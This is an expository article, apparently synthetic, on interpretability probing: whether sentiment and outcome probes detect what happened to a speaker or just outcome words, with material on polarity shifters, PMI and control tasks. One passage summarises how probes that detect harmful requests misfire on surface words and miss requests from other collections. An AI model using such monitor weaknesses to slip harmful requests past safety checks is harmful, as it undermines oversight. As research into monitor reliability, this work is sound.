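# Word Cues and Context in Probing Language Models for Sentiment and Outcomes

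## Why recognising a word can look like understanding an outcome

Interpretability research tries to work out what a language model represents by examining the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Some of this research studies valence, which is how positive or negative a text, event or feeling is. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small language models sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today". If a classifier could tell the two kinds of sentence apart every time using only a model's internal numbers, what would that show?

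The two sentences differ only in "accepted into" and "rejected from", so a classifier could tell them apart just by spotting the word "rejected" or "from". Separating them therefore doesn't show that the model represents whether something good or bad happened to the speaker. Venkatesh raises the same worry about earlier research on emotion in language models.

"Accepted" and "rejected" are outcome words, which name how something turned out. In this pair they are also lexical cues, meaning words whose presence alone predicts the label. The same problem arises well beyond PhD admissions. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, asks whether the "emotion circuits" that researchers have reported in language models respond to emotional meaning or to words such as "devastated". The earlier studies that Keeman reviews all used texts with explicit emotion words, so their results could not show which.

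### What researchers measure

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token in its embedding table, which holds one vector (a long row of numbers) per token. Training sets these vectors, and they stay fixed afterwards. "Accepted" and "rejected" have different vectors, so two sentences that differ only in that word are already different before the model does any further processing.

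The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, 16 in the smallest of Venkatesh's models and 36 in the largest. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

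Here h(0) is the token's entry in the embedding table. The attention terms bring in information from other tokens, and the MLP terms transform each token's vector separately. The token "today" has the same embedding in both sentences, so its vector can differ between them only if attention brings in information from earlier in the sentence. That information might be a conclusion about the speaker's fortunes or little more than the fact that "rejected" occurred.

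A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from these vectors. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the text positive if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the probe's weights but not the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this separation between probe and model as a main weakness of the method, because a good score is evidence about the information in the vectors but not about whether the model uses it. The score also depends on the researcher's choice of probe and texts, as well as on the model.

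Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that scores every "accepted" sentence above every "rejected" sentence has an AUROC of 1, but a one-line script that searches for the word "accepted" would also score 1.

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in the space of possible vectors along which the property appears to vary. A simpler way to find a direction is to average the vectors from many "accepted" sentences, average those from many "rejected" sentences, and subtract one average from the other. The result reflects every average difference between the two sets, including the outcome words themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, the idea that models store concepts as directions is a useful approximation that holds in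 some settings, not a general law.

Activation patching changes a model's internal vectors, while probes only observe them. The researcher copies vectors from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. With the PhD pair, the "accepted" sentence could be the clean run, which supplies the vectors, and the "rejected" sentence the corrupted run, which receives them. If the model now leans towards replying "congratulations" where it had leaned towards "sorry", the copied vectors carried something that matters for the reply. Copying them before the first layer has done anything is the same as retyping the sentence with the other word in it.

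Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model processes other text. A researcher might take the direction from "rejected" to "accepted", add it while the model reads "I went to the library and borrowed a book today", and check whether the reply becomes warmer. If it does, the direction influences the output. That doesn't establish what the direction represents, because a push towards the words that usually accompany "accepted" would also make the reply warmer. Barez and colleagues caution that steering can affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

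### Three explanations of a successful measurement

A clean result from one of these methods may have any of three explanations. The measurement may have picked up the topic. If a researcher's good-news texts were mostly about weddings and the bad-news texts mostly about hospitals, a detector for hospitals would look like a detector for bad news. The measurement may also have picked up the outcome word. Or the model may have inferred what happened to the speaker, which requires contextual integration, the combining of several words to work out a meaning that none of them carries alone.

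The PhD pair rules out the first explanation, because both sentences have the same topic. It doesn't rule out the other two, because the word and the outcome change together. Venkatesh held the topic constant and checked whether the model's response changed sign when the news switched between good and bad. That check also rules out only the first explanation.

Distinguishing between the explanations requires texts that vary in more ways. If a measurement gives the "rejected" sentence a low valence score, the explanations predict different scores for altered versions of that sentence.

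| What the measurement picks up | New topic, same word: "I just got rejected from the city choir" | Same outcome, new wording: "The program gave my place to someone else" | Same word, meaning reversed: "The letter saying they had rejected me was a mistake, and I start in September" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | Score shifts with the topic | Stays low | Stays low |
| The outcome word | Stays low | Rises towards neutral | Stays low |
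| What happened to the speaker | Stays low | Stays low | Becomes high |

These cases are idealised, and a real measurement may well mix them. The new-wording column is a useful test only if the new text avoids the vocabulary of bad news altogether, because a detector that had learned that vocabulary would respond to "declined" or "turned down" as readily as to "rejected". The last column gives the sharpest contrast because the word suggests the opposite of the actual outcome. But a low score in that column is harder to interpret than a high one, because a model that generally combines words well might still fail on one awkward construction.

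### When detecting a word is a problem

A person who reads the "rejected" sentence learns the bad news mainly from the word "rejected", and a model that infers the outcome also has to register that word. We should therefore expect to find traces of the word in the model's vectors whether the model infers the outcome or only detects the word. For some purposes, detecting the word is enough. Someone who wants a rough count of complaints in a large pile of letters may not care how the classifier finds them.

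The word becomes a confound when a researcher claims that the model does more than recognise it, such as representing what happened to a person. Keeman compares this to a depression screening test that detects only patients who say "I am depressed". Such a test might be right about nearly everyone it flags, but it would be useless as a measure of depression because it would miss people who describe their lives without using the word. A study that recruited only patients who used the word would not reveal this problem.

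### Where the shortcut can sit

If a measurement follows the word, the shortcut may be in the probe, while the model does more than recognise the word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach a high score by memorising which words go with which label. If the words are enough to predict the label, nothing in the probe's training makes it use other information.

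Probes that detect harmful requests are the clearest example. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the internal vectors of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen requests from the same collections as the training data. But they wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process" (a routine programming operation). The probes also responded to phrasing. When the researchers replaced the dangerous part of a request but kept its phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still labelled most of the altered requests malicious.

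For three models, probes trained on one collection of harmful requests caught only 2–31% of the requests in another collection, HarmBench. When Wang and colleagues asked the same models to classify the HarmBench requests, the models got at least 96.5% right. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This seems fair as a conclusion about the probes, but the evidence about the models is weaker. The direct questions covered ordinary harmful and harmless requests but none like the Python example, so a model with only a broad sense of which words are alarming might also have passed.

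Probes can evidently pick up more than vocabulary, at least for some properties and some training texts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that identify what sort of capability a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, the probes for one Llama model beat a classifier that used only which words occurred, by 12 to 23 percentage points depending on the property.

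The shortcut can also be in the model itself. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six openly available models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared each model's preference for a right and a wrong continuation. Without the "not", the models preferred the right answer in 92–97% of cases. With it, they did so in 45–58%, where chance is 50%. Adding "not" moved the preference in the correct direction in 95–98% of cases, but often not far enough for the models to prefer the right answer. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the error to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that go with "amphibian", such as "frog". Switching off that attention from the best-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy to 64–69%.

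More recent models still have this problem. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that when a question is negated, current open and closed models repeat their original answer in 37–71% of cases. For example, they answer "Madrid" when asked which city is *not* the capital of Spain.

The cue can also be a grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts from several subject areas and gave each kind of fact its own grammatical pattern. When the researchers swapped in antonyms, which spoiled the meaning but kept the pattern, the models still produced the trained answer at least 90% of the time. One model answered "France" to the nonsense prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but prompts of this sort drew the trained answer in only 13–24% of cases.

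There is some evidence that shared wording affects the vectors a probe learns from. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared a sentence with a paraphrase of it and with a sentence that shared most of its words but meant something else. At every depth of the models they studied, the original's vector was sometimes closer to that of the similarly worded sentence than to that of the paraphrase, though less often in the later layers. A probe trained on such vectors is therefore learning from data in which wording is prominent.

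If the probe is at fault, training it on better texts may recover the model's representation of the outcome. But if the model represents only the word, no probe can find more, and the correct conclusion is that the model responds to the word. One way to distinguish these cases is to compare the probe's output with the model's own answers on texts where the word suggests a different outcome from the one described. If the answers match the outcome but the probe's output matches the word, the fault is more likely to be in the probe.

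The reverse can happen too. In the two models that Zhou and colleagues studied most closely, the middle layers usually built a usable representation of "not Y" that later layers could then outweigh, so a probe on the middle layers might well appear more accurate than the model's reply. Patching and steering don't need a probe, but they don't avoid the problem. Researchers usually judge both by the model's output, which a shortcut inside the model directly affects.

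## How words like rejected, failed and denied carry polarity and lose it

A probe or model can use the word "rejected" alone to detect bad news only if the two reliably occur together. They may always do so in sentences that researchers write for an experiment, but the link is much looser in ordinary English, for reasons that linguists had described well before anyone probed a language model.

### How strongly a word marks a label

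A word is distinctive for a label if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. A common measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The top of the fraction is the share of texts that contain the word and have the label. The bottom is the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero for an unrelated word and positive for a word that favours the label. The log-odds of a word compare two labels directly:

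log-odds(word) = log [ p(bad news | word) / p(good news | word) ]

The table applies both measures to an invented collection of 100 bad-news and 100 good-news messages, with logarithms to base 2.

| Word (invented counts) | Bad-news messages | Good-news messages | PMI with bad news | Log-odds of bad news | Log-odds after adding 1 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rejected | 18 | 2 | 0.85 | 3.17 | 2.66 |
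| denied | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 |
| email | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| accepted | 6 | 24 | −1.32 | −2.00 | −1.84 |

"Rejected" appears in 0.10 of the 200 messages, and 0.5 of the messages are bad news. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 of the messages. They actually occur together in 18 messages, a share of 0.09, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(0.09/0.05), or 0.85. "Denied" has a PMI of 1, the highest possible value here, but it appears in only one message. Researchers correct for such small counts by adding a constant to every count, which ranks "rejected" above "denied" again.

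*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) used pointwise mutual information, with 100 added to the counts, to find the words most associated with each label in a collection of sentence pairs. The labels mark whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "nobody" and "never" strongly indicated a contradiction. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that 58.4% of pairs with a negation in this kind of data were contradictions, against 33.3% by chance. But only 3.3% of contradictions contained a negation, so a detector that relied on negation would miss nearly all of them.

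These scores also depend on the collection of texts. Suppose a second invented collection consists of tenants' letters about eviction claims, and "rejected" occurs in 17 letters with good news and 3 with bad. Its log-odds of bad news are now −2.50. In a set of sentences built like the PhD pair, "rejected" never occurs with good news, so its PMI with bad news is as high as it can be, but only because the researcher wrote the sentences that way.

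### Verbs that reverse what they act on

Schulder, Wiegand and Ruppenhofer (2020), in *Automatic generation of lexica for sentiment polarity shifters*, treat "failed" and "denied", which most people would call negative words, as closer to "not". They class them as polarity shifters, which are verbs, nouns or adjectives that push the polarity of a phrase towards its opposite by negating or reducing something that was already the case or that people expected. Being denied a scholarship is bad because a scholarship is good. Shifters can also make a phrase about something bad positive, as in "alleviating pain". Even a shifter that sounds negative can do this, as "destroys" does when a medication destroys cancer cells.

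For an earlier lexicon, described in *Introducing a Lexicon of Verbal Polarity Shifters for English* (Schulder, Wiegand and colleagues, 2018), a trained annotator went through every sense of all 10,577 verbs in WordNet, a large lexical database. The annotator marked 1,220 verbs, about 12%, as polarity shifters in at least one sense. Only 23% of the shifters with several senses shift polarity in all of them. "Mark down" is a shifter when an agency marks down the value of someone's assets but not when a player marks down a high score. "Deny" also varies by sense. Denying someone a visa means withholding it, but denying a rumour only means disputing it, and the sentence may leave open how things turned out.

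Shifters also differ in what they act on, which is the direct object in 74% of the shifting senses, as in "the storm ruined their party", and the subject in 19%, as in "his confidence decreased". A system that labels "failed" as a shifter must therefore also identify what failed.

Schulder and colleagues estimate that these verbs, called verbal shifters, occur about 13 million times in 5.8 million Amazon reviews, as often as the 15 negation words they used for comparison. The estimate is rough because they treated all senses of a verb as equally frequent.

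*Simple and Phrasal Implicatives* (Karttunen, 2012) classifies verbs by what they imply about whether the event described after them happened. "Kim failed to call" implies that Kim didn't call, and "Kim did not fail to call" implies that Kim did. Karttunen writes this pattern as +− | −+, where the first sign in each pair is the polarity of the surrounding clause and the second shows whether the event happened. "Refuse to" has only the first half, +−. Someone who refused to sign did not sign, but someone who didn't refuse may or may not have signed, although readers often assume that they did.

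When implicative verbs are stacked, the reader works from the outside in. In Karttunen's example, "Kim almost failed to remember to eat breakfast", "almost" implies that the failure didn't happen, so Kim remembered and therefore ate breakfast. The noun can also change the implication. A person who wasted the chance to buy a game didn't buy it, but a person who wasted money to buy a game did.

Implicative verbs such as "failed" indicate whether something happened, but not whether anyone was pleased about it. For example, "failed to open the safe" is bad news about a locksmith and good news about a burglar.

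To tell whether a word like "denied" is positive or negative in context, we need to know whom the event helps or harms. Deng, Choi and Wiebe (2013), in *Benefactive/Malefactive Event and Writer Attitude Annotation*, label events as good or bad for the thing they act on, and separately label the writer's attitude to that thing. The two labels can differ. In their scheme, increasing costs is good for the costs, regardless of its effect on the people who pay them. Other words can reverse or preserve an event's effect. In "the reform prevented companies from hurting patients", "prevented" reverses the effect of "hurting", so the sentence describes something good for patients.

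Deng and colleagues tried the scheme on blogs and editorials about the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law. When two annotators both spotted an event, they agreed almost perfectly on its effect (κ = 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and nearly as well on the writer's attitude (0.89). They agreed less on which passages contained such an event, with an overlap score of 0.70. People can evidently make these judgements consistently, at least in political writing, where the author's side is usually obvious.

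*An Account of Opinion Implicatures* (2014) adds rules for inferring one attitude from another. If a writer dislikes something, a system can infer the writer's attitude to an event that helps or harms it. A system can also work backwards from the attitude to the event. If a mother is upset that a tree fell on a boy, she presumably feels warmly towards him.

### Working out the outcome

Put together, this work suggests a simple rule for the polarity of an outcome:

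outcome for the speaker = e × v × s

Here e is the effect of the verb, which is +1 if it produces, preserves or strengthens the thing it acts on, and −1 if it blocks, ends or weakens it. A "not" or a reversing verb changes the sign of e. The value v is +1 if that thing is good for some affected person, −1 if bad, and 0 if it makes no difference to them. Finally, s is +1 if the speaker is that person or on their side, and −1 if against them. When two parties want opposite things, it doesn't matter which one we pick, because v and s change sign together.

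| Sentence | e | v | s | Outcome for the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" | −1 | +1 (a place, to the applicant) | +1 | Bad |
| "The complaint against me was rejected" | −1 | +1 (the complaint, to the person who made it) | −1 | Good |
| "The attack failed" | −1 | +1 (the attack, to the attackers) | +1 or −1 | Bad for an attacker, good for a defender |
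| "The null hypothesis was rejected" | −1 | Unknown | +1 | Depends on what the researcher hoped for |
| "My biopsy came back positive" | +1 | −1 (the disease, to the patient) | +1 | Usually bad |
| "My contract was not renewed" | −1 ("renewed", reversed by "not") | +1 (the contract, to the employee) | +1 | Bad, if the speaker wanted to stay |

The complaint is the clearest example because the sentence contains everything the rule needs. The words "against me" show which side the speaker is on, but a detector for the word "rejected" would get the outcome wrong. "The attack failed" doesn't show the speaker's side, so we need more context to tell whether the outcome was good or bad for the speaker.

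In "rejected the null hypothesis", "rejected" is a technical term with little or no valence of its own. Researchers reject a null hypothesis, typically the assumption that there is no effect, when their data would be improbable if it were true. This is good news for a team hoping to show that a drug works, but bad news for a team hoping to show that it has no side effects.

The biopsy sentence fits the rule only if the reader knows that biopsies are often done to check for cancer. No verb in it acts on anything, and "positive" just means that the test found what doctors were looking for. The contract sentence has no negative outcome word apart from "not", and "renewed" on its own sounds like good news.

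A crude version of the rule does fairly well on real sentences. Schulder and colleagues looked up the polarity of a noun in a word list and reversed it if the verb was in their shifter lexicon. This method identified most cases of shifting, while two neural sentiment classifiers, from 2013 and 2018, missed most of them. Some of the gap arose because the older classifier got the polarity of only 47% of the nouns right, against 85% for the word list. Both classifiers had also trained on 11,855 sentences from film reviews, which contained only 30% of the shifters in the lexicon. The comparison therefore supports the rule more than it counts against language models in general, which train on far more text.

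The rule has gaps. It gives only a sign, and researchers disagree about whether "wasn't excellent" is negative or neutral. Some verbs also have their own polarity, so to "rough up" someone is bad even if we have no view of the victim. In "she just hates that lovely man", the hatred is hers but "lovely" is the speaker's opinion, so multiplying their signs would make no sense.

### Are negative outcome words more distinctive?

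In the patching experiment on "accepted" and "rejected", the effect of bad news peaked in earlier layers than the effect of good news. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" and "failed" are lexically distinctive and may need little context to trigger a response. This is plausible, but Venkatesh did not measure it. Within the PhD pair, "accepted" is just as distinctive as "rejected", because each occurs with only one kind of news. Any difference in distinctiveness therefore has to come from how the words are used in English generally, or in the models' training text.

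Negative words tend to be rarer than positive ones, and in that sense more informative. In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) combined human ratings of 1,034 English words with counts from about a trillion words of web text. They measured the information in a word as I(w) = −log P(w), which is larger for rarer words. The correlation between positivity and information was −0.37 in English, −0.33 in German and −0.40 in Spanish. When they used four-word sequences to account for context, the English correlation weakened to −0.25.

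A correlation of −0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between words, so it is weak evidence about any particular pair, such as "accepted" and "rejected". The frequency effect is also disputed. In *Positivity of the English language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011) rated over 10,000 common English words and found a positive bias that was broadly the same at all frequencies. Garcia and colleagues object that those ratings came from online workers without adequate checks. Even if they are right, a rare word is not necessarily distinctive of an outcome. In their data, "sunrise" is much rarer than "party", and neither word marks bad news.

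Word norms measure how good or bad people find a word in isolation. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses valence ratings for 13,915 English words, and *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) uses a larger lexicon, NRC-VAD, with 44,728 terms. A researcher could use such ratings to check whether "rejected" is rated further from neutral than "accepted".

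*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that more than half of 171 emotions fell on the negative side of a model's valence axis. Human ratings of the same words predicted an even stronger negative tilt, so the imbalance came from the choice of words, not the model.

Tokenisation could also create a difference, because a word that is a single token has its own vector from the start, while the model has to combine the pieces of a word split into several. A fair comparison needs positive and negative words with the same number of tokens in each model studied.

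The closest thing to a direct test uses emotion words. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) derived a direction for each emotion from stories that depict it, in six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. Hollowell then ranked the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly each direction favoured them, and checked the position of the emotion's own word. The comparison covered 50 positive and 87 negative words, all single tokens.

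In the four smaller models, the positive words ranked higher after the first layer, with median ranks of 1,000–1,900 compared with 6,700–11,300 for the negative words. Controlling for word frequency did not remove this lead. By the last layer, the negative words had overtaken the positive ones in all six models.

That counts somewhat against the idea that negative words generally have a head start. It doesn't refute Venkatesh's explanation, because "devastated" is not an outcome word and Hollowell's method doesn't test what drives a model's reply. A better test would use a large collection of texts whose outcomes people had labelled after reading them in full, and compare the log-odds of positive and negative outcome words with similar frequency, token count and strength of valence.

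### When a word colours a neutral statement

If nothing good or bad happened, v is zero and so is the outcome. Models often label such cases positive or negative anyway. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) calls this polarity association bias, a stereotyped link between a word or situation and an emotion. In one example, ChatGPT-3.5 labelled the sentence "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative and explained that the speaker wasn't looking forward to the work or school week.

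Chen and colleagues collected 7,323 texts from SemEval-2017 and 12,748 from GoEmotions, two social-media datasets. Human annotators had marked all of these texts as neutral. Five language models then labelled each text positive, negative or neutral, under six versions of the instructions that varied the wording and the order of the labels.

| Model | Neutral SemEval-2017 texts labelled positive or negative | Neutral GoEmotions texts labelled positive or negative |
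|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.2% | 86.2% |
| Smaller classifier trained on the same dataset | 27.3% | 21.0% |

To see whether particular words were responsible, the researchers counted the words in each text in categories such as work, leisure, family and anger. They grouped texts with similar counts and compared the groups' error rates. Gemma wrongly labelled texts positive more often in groups with more leisure words (a correlation of 0.74), and DeepSeek wrongly labelled texts negative more often in groups with more work words (0.77).

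The error rates are striking, but the evidence that words cause the errors is weaker. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, these are correlations, and texts with many work words may differ in other ways. Comparing groups also averages out the variation between individual texts, which tends to make correlations look stronger. The analysis left out texts with no words from a category, so it never compared texts with and without them. A more convincing test would change one word and keep the rest of the text fixed. Pairing each verb with each noun would extend this test to outcomes.

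Some of the errors may also be disagreements about what counts as neutral. One of the supposedly neutral texts is a headline about "courageous Americans" resisting media pressure to be thin, which a reader could reasonably call positive. The classifiers in the bottom row had an advantage because they learned what each dataset's annotators counted as neutral. When Chen and colleagues tested the classifier trained on SemEval-2017 on GoEmotions, its error rate rose from 27.3% to 57.2%.

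## How a probe comes to detect words, and the baselines that reveal it

When a language model labels a neutral sentence negative because the sentence mentions work, any reader can spot the mistake. A probe that relies on words is harder to catch, because its answers are right as long as the words in the test texts correlate with the outcomes. This reliance on words starts with how researchers build probes.

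### Building a probe and a direction

The usual probe is a logistic regression. Given the vector x that a model computes for a text, it estimates

p(good outcome) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, w · x is the weighted sum of those numbers, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that make this total as small as possible:

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))) + λ‖w‖²

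The sum runs over the training texts, with y = +1 for a good outcome and y = −1 for a bad one. A text adds almost nothing to the sum if the probe is confidently right about it, and a lot if the probe is confidently wrong. The last term discourages large weights. The probe will be trained to use anything in the vectors that predicts the labels, even if it has nothing to do with outcomes.

The subtraction of averages described earlier gives a simpler direction, the difference of means:

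d = (average x for good-outcome texts) − (average x for bad-outcome texts)

A text's score is then d · x. Hollowell extended this method to 171 emotions. Each emotion's direction is the average vector for stories about that emotion minus the average for all the stories. The 205,200 stories covered the same 100 topics for every emotion, with 12 stories for each pairing of emotion and topic. Hollowell then removed the directions that account for half the variation among emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect things like word frequency and formatting. Because every emotion has the same topics, the resulting directions can't be explained by topic, but they could still be explained by vocabulary, since stories about grief and stories about joy use different words whatever their topic.

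### When the word and the outcome always agree

Suppose a model's vectors contain only two numbers. The first is positive for the word "accepted" and negative for "rejected". The second represents what happened to the speaker. Good-news texts with "accepted" have an average vector of (3, 1), and bad-news texts with "rejected" have an average of (−3, −1). The difference of means is (6, 2), so the word counts three times as much as the outcome.

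The table compares five invented models to show whether the probe's accuracy would reveal this. In each model, both numbers vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 2. The researcher computes the direction from texts in which the word and the outcome always agree.

| Strength of the word signal | Strength of the outcome signal | Accuracy when word and outcome agree | Accuracy when they disagree |
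|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 0 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 1 | 94% | 10% |
| 2.24 | 2.24 | 94% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 90% |
| 0 | 3.16 | 94% | 94% |

On texts like those in the training set, accuracy depends only on the combined strength √(word² + outcome²), which is the same in every row. A researcher who tests only on such texts would therefore get 94% accuracy whether the model registers only the word or only the outcome.

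In this example we could read the proportions from the direction itself, because we know what each number stands for. Real vectors have thousands of numbers without such labels. Suppose a text's average vector is

m + c·u + o·v

where c is +1 or −1 for the polarity of the word, o is +1 or −1 for the outcome, and u and v are the unknown directions for each. If c always equals o, the difference of means is 2(u + v). The texts reveal the sum of u and v, but any way of dividing that sum between the two would fit them equally well.

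A few exceptions in the training texts don't help much. If word and outcome agree in a share q of the texts, and good and bad outcomes are equally common, the difference of means becomes

2[(2q − 1)u + v]

In the invented messages of the previous section, "rejected" accompanied bad news 18 times out of 20, so q = 0.9. For the model with signals of 3 and 1, this gives a direction of (4.8, 2), in which the word still has more than twice the weight of the outcome. The word's weight falls to zero only at q = 0.5, when the word no longer predicts the outcome.

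A logistic probe can favour the word even more than the difference of means does, because it gives less weight to noisy numbers. In this simple setting, each weight is proportional to the signal divided by the variance of the noise. Suppose the word and the outcome both have a signal of 2, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the word and 2 for the outcome. The difference of means weights them equally, while the logistic probe gives the word four times the weight. Real models may well represent outcomes more noisily than words, because identifying an outcome often takes judgement and detecting a word does not.

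### Checking for memorised words

The probe may have memorised which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

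A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorise almost any set of labels.

This check would be useless for the PhD pair because there are only two outcome words. Random labels would give both words the same label, reproduce the original task, or swap its labels, and a probe would easily learn any of these.

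With a larger vocabulary, the control task is informative, but it only rules out that the probe memorised arbitrary labels, and the link between "rejected" and bad news is not arbitrary. If a model's vectors for "rejected", "denied" and "failed" lie close together, a probe can use that grouping to do well on the real task and badly on the control task. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the vectors genuinely encode the property. For outcomes, this claim is too strong, because the encoded property could be the valence of the word rather than the outcome.

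Other researchers have criticised control tasks more generally. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in a control task, so the ideal probe for the control task would only memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that came out as the least selective on the control task and the most selective on the study's other tests. The study questions the assumption that a model's vectors contain nothing relevant to random labels. This assumption does look doubtful, because the vectors identify the word and the word determines the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe. Having to memorise a long list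 of words adds many bits to that total.

A recent variant looks more useful for outcome words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they detect more than position.

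A researcher could test whether a probe relies only on the presence of the word "rejected" by shuffling the outcome labels among texts that all contain it. If a probe trained on the real labels beats one trained on the shuffled labels, it must be using something else. These texts must include both good and bad outcomes, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

### Testing on words the probe has not met

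Memorised labels also don't help a probe if the test texts contain none of the training words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the characters in words, relies on this instead of a control task.

A random split of a model's vocabulary can put "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, because they are separate tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes this and therefore repeats its analysis with all forms of a word on the same side of the split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to pairs of words. If "body" and "leg" are in the training set, "bodies" and "legs" can't appear in the test set. The paper also discards any pair that combines a training word with a test word.

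*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for signs that a model has memorised a text. Without such precautions, a probe trained to tell one memorised text from one control text was 100% accurate on every model, but only because it had learned the tokens. One of the memorised texts, a software licence, begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied". To fix this, the researchers trained the probe on all but one of the texts and tested it on the one left out.

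For outcomes, a researcher could train a probe on texts with "accepted" and "rejected" and test it on texts with "hired" and "fired". A probe that classifies the test texts correctly has learned more than the two training words. But it might only have learned a direction that separates positive words from negative ones, which would work for "fired" without any information about who lost a job. Removing all outcome words from the test texts is a stronger check.

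### What a classifier can do with words alone

Researchers can measure how well a classifier performs using words alone, instead of restricting the words. The standard tool is a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that receives the words in a text without their order. A common version uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which represents each text as a list with one number per word. Each number is based on how often the word occurs in the text, with less weight given to words that occur in most texts. The researcher then trains a logistic regression on these lists, using the same labels as for the probe.

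Three recent studies ran a TF-IDF classifier alongside their probes. *Structured but Silent* examined what a user's request calls for, and counted a prediction as correct only if the probes got all three properties of the request right: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) distinguished ten emotions in short descriptions of people's experiences. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) sorted exam and course questions into six levels of difficulty, from recalling a fact to creating something new.

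| Study and task | Chance | Words only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structured but Silent*, 920 ordinary requests | 12.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% |
| *Structured but Silent*, 220 misleading requests | 12.5% | 38.6% | 60.5% |
| Bollepally and colleagues, ten emotions | 10% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Raimondi and Gabbrielli, six levels of question | 16.7% | 73% | about 90% |

The *Structured but Silent* figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the study's three other models gave similar results. The probes scored higher in every comparison, but on ordinary texts the words alone gave 77–87% of the probes' improvement over chance. The emotion probe, for example, scored 54 points above chance but only 9 points above the words alone.

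How much a probe improves on a word-only baseline depends on the task. For the levels of question, the probe led by about 17 points. The malicious-request probes described earlier could improve on it only slightly. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words from the same collections, and its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Those collections therefore couldn't have revealed whether the probes used the words or something else, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. The probes' false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words are more direct evidence that they used the words.

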